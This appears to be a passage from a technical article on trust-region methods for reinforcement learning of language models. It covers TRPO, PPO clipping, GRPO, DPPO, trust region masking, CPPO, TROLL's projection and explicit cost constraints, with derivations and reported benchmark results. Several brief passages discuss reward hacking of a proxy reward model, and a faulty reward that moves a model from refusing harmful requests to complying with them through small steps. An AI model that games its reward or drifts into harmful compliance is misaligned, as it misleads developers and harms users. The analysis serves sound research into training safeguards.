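For long responses, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the step is extremely short. With 1,000 tokens, a $D$ of 0.001 and a maximum reward of 1, the error term is 2 × 1,000 × 999 × 0.000001, or about 2. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the surrogate cannot exceed $T \times D$, which is 1 here, so the bound does not guarantee an improvement. For that, $D$ must be below about $1/(2T)$, which is 0.0005 for 1,000 tokens and 0.00003 for 16,000.

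Qi and colleagues also prove a bound whose error term is $4\xi$ times the average total variation summed over the response. This term grows linearly with response length instead of quadratically, but it equals 4 in the same example if every token reaches the maximum.

In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived several bounds tighter than the classical one. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical error term is 1,677. Their best figure is 8.2, or 4.1 if the total variation between the distributions of whole responses is assumed to be 0.05. Both figures exceed the maximum reward of 1, and a total variation of 0.05 by itself limits the change in expected reward to at most 0.05.

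The bound therefore explains why short steps are safer and which quantities matter, but it does not guarantee that the steps developers take in practice are safe, so the case for particular methods depends on experiments.

### A TRPO step

Trust region policy optimization, or TRPO, is the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues built from their theorem. The theory called for a penalty on the largest KL divergence in any context, but the coefficient it gave made steps tiny, and no other fixed coefficient worked well across tasks. They replaced the penalty with a limit, and the largest divergence with an average over the contexts in the batch:

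$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big] \le \delta$$

One update has five stages:

1. The current policy acts, and the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action.
2. The algorithm computes $g$, the gradient of the surrogate objective.
3. It approximates the KL divergence of a weight change $\Delta$ as $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}A\Delta$, where $A$ is the Fisher information matrix, and solves $As = g$ for the direction $s$. This direction, the natural gradient, gives the most improvement per unit of KL divergence. An iterative method finds it without ever writing out $A$.
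4. It scales the step by $\sqrt{2\delta/(s^{\top}As)}$, which would use up the whole KL limit if the approximation were exact.
5. It measures the true surrogate and KL divergence at the new weights, and shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within the limit. This is the line search.

Suppose a policy has a single weight $\theta$ and starts its response with "Sure" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Then $A = p(1-p)$. With $\delta = 0.01$, a policy at 50% gets a step of 0.28, which takes it to 57% at a KL divergence of almost exactly 0.01. A policy at 1% gets a step of 1.42, which takes it to 4% at a divergence of 0.017, because the approximation is poor over such a long step. The line search rejects that step. Halving the step takes the policy to 2% at a divergence of 0.003, which is within the limit.

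Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO with $\delta = 0.01$ on simulated robots, which learned to swim, hop and walk. With a natural gradient method that used a fixed penalty coefficient, the robots learned the easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward. Without the line search, an occasional large step ruined the policy. The largest network tested had 33,500 weights, and the calculations with $A$ are hard to scale to language models.

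### PPO's clipped objective

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, needs only ordinary gradients. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the KL constraint with a change to the objective. With $r_t$ as the ratio of a sampled token's new probability to its probability under the sampling policy, and $A_t$ now as its advantage, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

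where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. A common value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises with the token's probability up to 0.60 and is flat beyond that, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. If its advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.40. If the probability has moved the wrong way, for example down to 0.30 with a positive advantage, the minimum is the unclipped term and the gradient pushes the probability back up.

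The 2017 experiments compared methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Removing the clip lowered the average to −0.39, mainly because of a very bad result on one task. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74. That penalty measured distance from the sampling policy rather than from a fixed reference model.

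In the paper's words, clipping "removes the incentive" to move the ratio outside the range. It does not keep the ratio inside, for several reasons:

- At the start of a batch every ratio should be 1, and there the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one. The learning rate alone determines how far the first step goes.
- All tokens share the same weights. After PPO drops a token from the gradient, updates for other tokens can continue to move its probability.
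- The ratio concerns only the sampled token. In the earlier three-token model, which went from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), half the probability moved from "Sorry" to "Sure". If the sampled token was "Well", its ratio is exactly 1.

PPO therefore has no region that it enforces. TROLL, by contrast, projects the token probabilities themselves back within a limit.

### GRPO and GSPO

PPO normally trains a second network to predict rewards, and uses its predictions to calculate advantages. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but removes this network. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt from the response's own reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so when a final answer is wrong, training makes the correct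 steps less likely along with the mistakes.

Many implementations raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to about 1.28 and leave the lower limit at 0.8. This variant, called Clip-Higher, allows the probabilities of unlikely tokens to increase more.

GSPO clips a single ratio for the whole response. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios because the raw ratio would compound over hundreds of tokens. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, classify GSPO as using the same estimate of divergence as PPO, applied to complete responses instead of tokens. Opposite changes can cancel in the geometric mean. If one token's probability doubles and another's halves, together they leave the mean unchanged.

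### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even before the first update on a batch, the ratios are often not exactly 1. Developers generate responses with an inference engine built for speed and compute gradients with separate training software. The two programs add numbers in different orders and at different precision, so rounding errors make their probabilities differ slightly even with identical weights. The differences can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a small rounding difference can change which ones a token goes through. Some systems also generate responses with weights that are several updates old.

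Li and colleagues explain how PPO can make this worse. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. When the advantage is negative, PPO's minimum selects the unclipped term, so the numerical discrepancy gives the token 900 times its usual weight in the gradient.

Qi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning needs a trust region even at its usual learning rates of around one millionth. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should reach 100% accuracy. Two methods without a trust region collapsed as the gap grew between the probabilities computed by the training engine and those computed by the inference engine. A method that measured its limit from probabilities recomputed by the training engine also collapsed, so the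 limit has to be measured from the probabilities that the inference engine actually used.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. Blocking updates on below-average responses where the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough, but blocking only falls of 0.8 or more was not. The harmful updates were at most 0.5% of the total. This is good evidence that training needs some limit on each step, but it does not show that the limit should differ from PPO's. A fall of 0.5 always brings the ratio to 0.5 or below, so PPO would block the same updates if it measured the ratio against the inference engine's probabilities.

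### Masking by divergence

The argument against PPO's limit is that it can block a small change in probability while allowing a much larger one. In the earlier example from Qi and colleagues, PPO's usual ratio range of 0.8 to 1.2 clips a rare token's rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 but allows a common token's fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves far more probability.

Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization or DPPO, drops a token from the gradient when two conditions hold: the update would push its ratio further from 1, and the estimated divergence $D_t$ between the two next-token distributions exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

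$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_t\,(r_t - 1) > 0 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The simplest estimate, the binary form, treats the vocabulary as two items: the sampled token and everything else. Total variation is then just the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. If the rare token has a positive advantage and the common one a negative advantage, the rules give these results:

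| Change in probability | Ratio | PPO | Binary total variation, limit 0.15 | Binary KL, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | drops it | 0.0099, keeps it | 0.009, keeps it |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | keeps it | 0.19, drops it | 0.18, drops it |

However, which changes DPPO blocks depends on its threshold. Qi and colleagues used a total variation limit of 0.2 in most of their larger runs, and at that setting DPPO would also allow the common token's change. For their longest responses, of about 16,000 tokens, that limit is more than 6,000 times the largest value at which the bound could guarantee improvement.

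The top-K form tracks the 20 most likely tokens, adds the sampled one if it is not among them, and groups the rest together. In one of the paper's runs, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. Both forms can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it. In the three-token example with "Well" as the sampled token, the binary form gives 0 and the top-K form gives the correct 0.5. Training nevertheless worked about equally well with either form.

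*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that DPPO's mask acts only when the policy is already outside the region and the update would take it further out. DPPO measures distance better than PPO does, but like PPO, it only removes the incentive to move further away.

### What DPPO gains

Qi and colleagues first checked whether clipping rare tokens slows learning. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and lifted the clip for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the model learned substantially faster. Lifting only the upper limit helped little. With only the lower limit lifted, the model learned quickly at first, but then its responses lost their variety and its performance dropped. In a similar run, the tokens that GRPO clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words that organise a chain of reasoning, such as "Wait",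 "Next" and "Thus".

Five larger experiments trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached a higher final score in all five. Training collapsed in one experiment with GRPO and in another with CISPO, a method that keeps the gradient for every token.

DPPO also outperformed GRPO with a learned reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on general instructions and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses with those of a baseline. Adjusted for response length, the model's win rate was 59.4% before training, 77.1% after GRPO and 80.9% after DPPO. Without the adjustment, the rates were 69.4%, 72.2% and 79.9%.

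Later work in 2026 refines the mask. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, point out that DPPO measures distance over the whole distribution but judges the direction of an update from the sampled token alone. Suppose again that the policy has gone from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and that the sampled token is "Well", now with a negative advantage. Its ratio is 1, so DPPO keeps the update. But lowering "Well" sends most of the freed probability to "Sure", which is already too high, and the divergence grows. Zhou and colleagues calculate the sign of this change from

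$$\dot{D} = (\pi_k - \mu_k) + \sum_i \pi_i(\mu_i - \pi_i)$$

where $k$ is the sampled token. They drop the update if the policy is outside the region and $A_t\dot{D}$ is positive. In the example $\dot{D}$ is −0.2, so a negative advantage means that the divergence will grow. The formula predicts the effect of one token's update, while the real update combines those of the whole batch. They report better training across several model sizes and numerical precisions.

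Cai and colleagues classify the methods in this family by which divergence they use and how they estimate it. PPO uses total variation and estimates it from a single token's probability ratio. Weighting that estimate by the token's original probability gives something close to DPPO's binary form, and this weighting improved results for every divergence they tried. The best combination, weighted KL divergence, raised average scores over PPO's usual rule by 50% in mathematics and 14% in programming. They found the threshold very hard to tune when tracking the top K tokens, although Qi and colleagues had found that version about as good as the binary one.

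### Dropping whole responses

Li and colleagues argue that no token mask can restore the improvement guarantee, because the bound depends on the largest divergence between the two policies in any context. Removing a token from the gradient changes the next update but not the existing divergence between them. The surrogate's error also accumulates over a response, so one token far outside the trust region makes the whole response unreliable as evidence.

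Their alternative, trust region masking, computes the KL divergence at every token and drops the entire response if the largest value exceeds a threshold. A second version uses the average instead. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and limiting either the maximum to 0.05 or the average to 0.001 kept training stable. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 each failed alone but worked together, because the limit on the maximum excludes responses with isolated large deviations and the limit on the average excludes those with many small ones.

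Dropping responses also leaves the two policies unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mask drops nothing if every context the model can reach satisfies the limit, and that the bound does not apply if some contexts break it. In the second case, even a few dropped responses may account for much of the objective. The mask still has practical uses. A high acceptance rate is evidence that the condition holds, and they recommend keeping it above 70%. Dropping responses with extreme ratios also removes the largest source of noise in the gradient. They prove a weaker guarantee that does not need the condition, but the guaranteed improvement shrinks as more responses are dropped. With a maximum reward of 1, dropping 10% of responses reduces it by 0.1.

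The rule also drops long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask drops about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 80% of 16,000-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

### Limits that vary within a response

Changing a token affects everything after it, so earlier changes affect more of the response. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to divide the permitted divergence among tokens. Its method, CPPO, masks tokens as DPPO does but changes the threshold in two ways.

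The limit on each token's total variation is $\delta/w_t$, where the weight $w_t$ falls steadily from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last. With $\delta = 0.15$, the limit loosens from 0.15 to about 0.19 over the response.

CPPO also keeps a running budget. If $S$ is the weighted divergence so far, $W$ the sum of the weights so far, and $\delta_b$ the permitted average, the next token must satisfy

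$$w_t D_t \le \min\{\delta,\; \delta + \delta_b W - S\}$$

Suppose $\delta_b$ is 0.015 and the weights so far add up to 100. If the average divergence has been 0.01, it is within the budget and the ordinary limit of 0.15 applies. If the average has been 0.016, the next token's limit falls to 0.15 + 1.5 − 1.6, or 0.05.

Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen models with each method and tested them on problems from three years of the AIME mathematics competition. The table gives the percentage correct:

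| Method | 1.7B, already post-trained | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | collapsed |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Trust region masking, maximum | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust region masking, average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO did best on every model. It did worse when Mao and colleagues shuffled the same token limits among positions, so their order matters. However, Mao and colleagues designed CPPO, and each figure is a run's best score on the test problems, which hides any later decline.

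The other rows only partly support the case for trust regions. CISPO, which has no trust region, beat DPPO on the three smaller models but collapsed on the largest, which also wrote the longest responses. The rule closest to the theory, which drops responses based on their maximum divergence, scored below DPPO on every model and did very badly on the largest.

CPPO's improvement bound is tighter than the one for a uniform limit, but both are far too loose to explain the results. With the settings above, the error term for an 8,000-token response is about 360,000 for CPPO and 2.9 million for a uniform limit, while the reward cannot exceed 1.

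### What the guarantee concerns

Even if the bound held at every step, it would guarantee only that the expected training reward rises. When that reward is a proxy, a better trust region can help the policy exploit it. In the AlpacaEval experiment, the reward model's score under DPPO was 51.3 after 150 steps and 70.3 after 450, compared with 45.2 for GRPO at step 450. But the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking and report the result from step 150.

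The limit also resets with every batch, because the updated model becomes the next sampling policy. Total drift therefore has no limit, as in the earlier example of ten small steps.

The terms of the bound are the expected reward, the length of the response and the distance from the sampling policy, none of which describes acceptable behaviour. If a faulty reward function scores compliance with harmful requests above refusal, a model that refuses them can learn to comply through a series of short steps, each of which stays inside the trust region and raises the reward as the theory guarantees.

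## Projecting token distributions back into a trust region

PPO and DPPO drop a token from the gradient once the policy has moved too far, but neither moves the policy back. TROLL (Trust Region Optimization for Large Language models), which Becker and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, replaces an oversized change with the nearest permitted one. It projects the whole next-token distribution at each position in a response, and the training objective uses the projected distribution in place of the model's own output.

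The method comes from robot control. Otto, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies that choose movements from a Gaussian distribution. They added a final layer to the network that pulls the distribution's mean and covariance back within a set distance of the previous policy's. For the mean $m$, the layer computes

$$\tilde m = \frac{m + \omega\, m_{\text{old}}}{1+\omega}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\frac{d^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

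where $d^2$ is the squared distance between the new and old means, scaled by the old covariance. If $d^2$ is 0.12 and the limit $\epsilon$ is 0.03, then $\omega$ is 1 and the layer returns the midpoint. The version that used KL divergence finished ahead of PPO on four of five simulated robot tasks. The largest gap was on a running robot, with a score of 4,255 against 2,880.

A language model chooses among 100,000 or more separate tokens, so TROLL needs a different projection and a cheaper way to store the distributions.

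### The projection for one token

Let $\mu$ be the sampling policy's next-token distribution in some context, and $\pi$ the distribution that the network gives after some updates. TROLL looks for the distribution $q$ that solves

$$\min_q\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \mu) \le \epsilon$$

If $\pi$ is already within the limit, the answer is $\pi$ itself. Otherwise a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ turns the problem into minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi) + \eta\,[\mathrm{KL}(q\|\mu) - \epsilon]$. Setting the derivative for each token $a$ to zero gives

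$$(1+\eta)\ln q(a) = \ln \pi(a) + \eta \ln \mu(a) + \text{constant}$$

$$q(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a)^{\frac{1}{1+\eta}}\;\mu(a)^{\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}}$$

The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, rescaled to add up to 1. The updated policy has weight $1/(1+\eta)$, so only one number remains to be found, however large the vocabulary. The right $\eta$ maximises the dual function

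$$g(\eta) = -\eta\epsilon - (1+\eta)\ln \sum_a \pi(a)^{\frac{1}{1+\eta}}\mu(a)^{\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}}$$

The slope of $g$ is $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\mu) - \epsilon$, so $g$ peaks where the divergence equals the limit $\epsilon$. Becker and colleagues search for the peak by bracketing. Their code evaluates $g$ at several evenly spaced values of $\ln \eta$, keeps the interval around the best one, and repeats. It does this for many tokens in parallel.

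Take the earlier three-token model, where the sampling policy gives "Sorry", "Well" and "Sure" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the updated policy gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With TROLL's default $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the search settles at an $\eta$ of about 2.5:

| $\eta$ | Weight on updated policy | Resulting distribution | KL from sampling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) | 0.82 |
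| 1 | 0.5 | (0.46, 0.24, 0.30) | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.333 | (0.55, 0.24, 0.22) | 0.071 |
| 2.5 | 0.285 | (0.57, 0.23, 0.19) | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.2 | (0.61, 0.23, 0.16) | 0.023 |

Both policies gave "Well" a probability of 0.20, but it ends up at 0.23. A geometric mean gives less total probability to tokens on which the policies disagree, so the probabilities sum to less than 1, and rescaling then raises every token's probability.

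### Gradients at the edge of the region

Suppose the sampled token is "Sure" and its advantage is positive. Its ratio is 6, far above PPO's limit of 1.2, so PPO gives it no gradient. TROLL instead uses the projected ratio, 0.19/0.1 or about 1.9, which still depends on the network's output.

Computing the gradient requires knowing how $\eta$ changes with the network's output. Becker and colleagues use implicit differentiation to find this, which avoids the wasted computation of differentiating through every step of the search. The divergence has to remain equal to $\epsilon$ after a small change in the output, and this condition determines how $\eta$ must change. The resulting formula needs only a few lines of code.

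The remaining gradient is limited because the projected distribution can only move along the boundary of the region. In the example, the highest probability "Sure" can have in the region is 0.207, which it reaches when "Sorry" and "Well" keep their original proportions of 7 to 2. The projection put "Sure" at 0.195 and left "Well" with a higher probability relative to "Sorry" than those proportions would give it. The gradient therefore raises the network's scores for "Sure" and "Sorry" and lowers its score for "Well". The projected ratio changes by about 0.08 per unit of change in the score for "Sure", compared with 2.4 for the ratio without projection or clipping. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, the boundary in each direction would be a single point and this gradient would be zero.

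### Pulling the network back

Projection changes the distribution used in the objective but not the network. In the example, the network still gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6, and it generates the next batch of responses without the projection.

Otto and colleagues explain why the projection cannot simply stay attached. It takes the old policy as an input, and that policy was itself a projection that depended on an older one. Running the latest policy would require every earlier network. They instead train the network to imitate its own projection, and TROLL does the same:

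$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(\frac{q_t(y_t)}{\mu_t(y_t)}\,A_t \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t \,\|\, \bar q_t\big)\right)\right]$$

The bar marks the projected distribution as a constant in the second term, so the network moves toward the projection and not the reverse. For tokens inside the region, $\pi_t$ and $q_t$ are identical, so this term is zero. Becker and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout.

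In the example, the regression term is 0.43 nats, and its gradient pushes the score for "Sure" down by about 0.41. The reward term pushes the score up by 0.08 for each unit of advantage. With an advantage of 1, the combined effect still lowers the score until the network is close to the permitted region. Under PPO's clipping, this token would contribute no gradient.

### Keeping only the likely tokens

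Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so storing a full distribution for every position of every response would take too much memory. TROLL therefore keeps only the most likely tokens needed to cover 99.999% of the probability, up to a maximum of 64, plus the sampled token. This usually comes to 5 to 10 tokens. Every other token gets the same tiny default probability, such as $10^{-12}$.

The limit then applies to the shortened distributions $p'$ and $q'$, so the full distributions $p$ and $q$ might differ by more. Becker and colleagues prove that

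$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,q') + \delta \ln\frac{\delta}{q_{\min}}$$

where $\delta$ is the discarded probability, $q_{\min}$ is the smallest probability in $q$, and $\gamma$ is a rescaling factor very close to 1. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $q_{\min}$ at the smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic represents at full precision, the last term is 0.00076. A limit of 0.05 on the shortened distributions therefore guarantees at most 0.0508 on the full ones.

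The proof assumes that both policies keep the same tokens and that those tokens have the same total probability. An update can break this assumption by making a negligible token much more likely. Suppose the sampling policy's shortened distribution omits a token with a probability of one in a million, and the update raises that probability to 0.3%. The true divergence is about 0.02 nats, but the shortened one is about 0.06 because the calculation replaces the token's original probability with a default of $10^{-12}$. In this case, TROLL would be stricter than intended and project an update that was within the limit.

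### Results against clipping

Becker and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Apertus families, replacing only the clipping in existing algorithms. The main mathematics dataset had 16,893 training problems and 1,024 held-out ones. They also tested the models on seven other mathematics benchmarks. A program checked each final answer.

They compared TROLL with clipping under five algorithms. Besides PPO, GRPO and GSPO, these were Dr.GRPO, which removes GRPO's bias toward longer responses, and REINFORCE++, which normalises advantages over the whole batch. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training, with clipping first and TROLL second:

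| Algorithm | Qwen3-8B, held-out | Qwen3-8B, other tests | Qwen2.5-7B, held-out | Qwen2.5-7B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0, 69.1 | 54.1, 55.1 | 32.3, 38.9 | 31.3, 35.0 |
| Dr.GRPO | 65.3, 67.4 | 54.9, 54.6 | 33.1, 38.9 | 31.7, 35.9 |
| PPO | 60.2, 71.5 | 50.8, 59.1 | 32.4, 35.3 | 31.9, 34.9 |
| GSPO | 0.0, 70.6 | 0.0, 58.0 | 9.3, 39.0 | 12.7, 33.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6, 72.8 | 52.0, 57.8 | 32.3, 38.0 | 31.1, 34.4 |

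Clipping beats TROLL in only one of these 20 comparisons, by 0.3 points, for Qwen3-8B trained with Dr.GRPO and evaluated on the other tests. It also beats TROLL in one of the ten comparisons on training problems, where Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO reached 44.4% with clipping and 43.1% with TROLL.

The averages include some benchmarks on which TROLL did worse than clipping. Under GRPO, Qwen3-8B scored 6 to 11 points higher with TROLL on the three sets of competition problems, but lower on three of the other four benchmarks. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, it solved 81.2% with TROLL and 88.9% with clipping. Across both models, all five algorithms and all seven benchmarks, clipping did better in 11 of 70 comparisons and tied in two.

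GSPO's collapse, the most striking result in the table, may not be a fair test of clipping. GSPO clips the geometric mean of a response's token ratios, which varies much less than the ratio of a single token. Becker and colleagues list a clip value of 0.2. If they used it for GSPO too, a 1,000-token response would have to become about $10^{79}$ times as likely before the upper limit applied, so those runs would have had almost no restriction. The other four algorithms give a more reliable estimate of TROLL's advantage, about 2 to 11 points on the held-out problems, although their baseline used the ordinary symmetric limit and not Clip-Higher. BAPO, an adaptive clipping method, did slightly better than ordinary clipping in the paper's tests but clearly worse than TROLL.

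The gains were larger in programming, where the reward was the share of test cases the code passed. For Qwen3 models trained with GRPO, TROLL raised success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with TROLL beat the 4-billion-parameter model trained with clipping. On grade-school mathematics, several Llama models began to improve after far fewer steps with TROLL. TROLL also stabilised GPG, which has no clipping and diverged without the projection.

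### Where the advantage comes from

TROLL and clipping each act on slightly more than 0.1% of tokens for most of training, or about one token in a 1,000-token response, though TROLL's share tends to rise later. The methods must therefore differ in which tokens they restrict and what they do with them.

Becker and colleagues varied the settings on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Tightening $\epsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.01 slowed learning, but the model reached a similar final score. Loosening it to 0.25 lowered the score. Keeping at most 16 tokens, with a looser threshold for discarded probability, also hurt performance. Keeping up to 256, with a tighter threshold, gave no benefit.

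Another experiment increased the number of responses per batch from 256 to 2,048, so the model went through more updates before generating new responses. Performance fell with each doubling under clipping but remained stable under TROLL. TROLL's advantage therefore grew as the samples got older, which is the paper's best evidence that the projection works as a trust region should.

A method from June 2026 supports the idea that pulling the policy back matters. DRPO, introduced in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, multiplies each token's gradient by

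$$1 - s\,\frac{|\pi(y_t) - \mu(y_t)|}{\delta}$$

where $s$ is 1 if the update would move the token's probability further from the sampling policy and −1 if it would bring it closer. Once the probability has changed by more than $\delta$, an update that would take it further reverses direction. DRPO matched or exceeded the best baseline in all six of its training settings, which included mixture-of-experts models and 8-bit arithmetic. A variant that behaved exactly like DPPO inside the region, and like DRPO only outside it, did about as well as the full method. That suggests the gain comes from the correction outside the region.

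The paper gives DRPO's threshold $\delta$ as 12.5, which weakens this explanation. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so every multiplier would lie between 0.92 and 1.08, and no update would ever reverse. The 12.5 may instead be the strength of the regulariser.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the trust region to set clipping limits for each sampled token. These limits are the highest and lowest probabilities that any distribution in the region could give the token. The paper proves that the distributions that reach these limits keep all the other tokens in their original proportions, which again reduces the problem to a search for one number. With the KL limit from the example, the probability of "Sure" could rise from 0.1 to 0.207, a ratio of about 2.1 instead of PPO's 1.2. BandPO did better than GRPO with either ordinary clipping or Clip-Higher on three models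 of 3 to 8 billion parameters. However, it still removes the gradient beyond the limit, and it checks only the sampled token.

The main comparisons for DRPO, BandPO, DPPO and CPPO do not include TROLL, so the evidence that TROLL beats clipping comes from its own developers. They tested only dense models and left mixture-of-experts models, where the mismatch between sampler and trainer is largest, to future work. Mao and colleagues' results with CPPO also suggest that TROLL might improve if its limit varied by position.

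### What the projection guarantees

The projected distribution always satisfies the limit, up to the small error from discarded tokens, but the network's own output may exceed it. TROLL strictly constrains the distribution used in the objective but only penalises the network, and a large enough advantage can outweigh the penalty. Otto and colleagues measured this gap for their robots and found that a weaker regression term let the unprojected policy move further from the old one. TROLL also projects when it computes the loss, before the weights change, so it does not check the policy after the last update on a batch. That policy becomes the next sampling policy even if it exceeds the limit.

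Enforcing $\epsilon = 0.05$ exactly does not restore the improvement guarantee either, because a KL divergence of 0.05 allows a total variation of up to about 0.16. For a 1,000-token response, the classical bound requires a total variation below 0.0005.

TROLL's trust region, like others, limits distance, not behaviour. It would allow all ten small steps that took the model from mostly refusing to mostly complying in the earlier example, but would restrict an attempt to reverse the whole change within one batch.

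## The case for explicit limits on behaviour

A developer can measure the unwanted behaviour directly and set a limit on it, instead of limiting how far the model can move overall. The model can then change freely in every other respect.

The argument is strongest when distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of whether behaviour is acceptable. A model that learns to solve new kinds of mathematics problem has to write text that the reference policy would rarely have written. A KL penalty penalises this change even though none of the text is harmful. If the reference policy behaves badly, the penalty also discourages correcting it. Entesari and Fazlyab's Llama model has a 79% rate of harmful responses, so removing them all would take a KL divergence of at least 1.56 nats.

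A limit is also easier to choose than a penalty weight. A developer can decide that at most 1% of responses may be harmful, but would struggle to say how many points of reward to subtract for each harmful response. The right penalty also changes with the reward. In the earlier example of a faulty reward, with $\beta = 1$, subtracting 0.54 points for "Sure" holds its probability at 0.15. If the reward doubles, the same penalty lets the probability rise to 0.32, and holding it at 0.15 requires a penalty of 1.54 points.

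The price of this approach is that the developer must name each behaviour in advance and have a reliable way of scoring it.

### The constrained problem

In reinforcement learning, a task with rewards, costs and a threshold for each cost is a constrained Markov decision process. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The acceptable region contains every policy whose expected costs stay within their thresholds. With a single constraint cost $c$ and threshold $d$, the problem is

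$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(y)] \le d$$

As derived earlier, the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$ plus a constant, where $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ is the best policy without the limit. Maximising the objective inside the acceptable region therefore gives the acceptable policy with the smallest KL divergence from $\pi_r$, which is the projection of $\pi_r$ onto that region.

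### The nearest acceptable policy

To project a policy $\pi$ that breaks the limit, minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_q[c] - d)$ over distributions $q$, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives $\ln q(y) = \ln \pi(y) - \lambda c(y)$ plus a constant, so

$$q(y) \;\propto\; \pi(y)\,e^{-\lambda c(y)}$$

This is an exponential tilt of $\pi$, and the right $\lambda$ is the one that brings the expected cost down to exactly $d$.

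Suppose $c$ is 1 for an unacceptable response and 0 for any other. The tilt then divides the odds of an unacceptable response by $e^\lambda$. It leaves the acceptable responses in their original proportions to one another, and does the same for the unacceptable ones. If $\pi$ gives unacceptable responses with probability $p$, then

$$e^{\lambda} = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{(1-p)\,d}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = d\ln\frac{d}{p} + (1-d)\ln\frac{1-d}{1-p}$$

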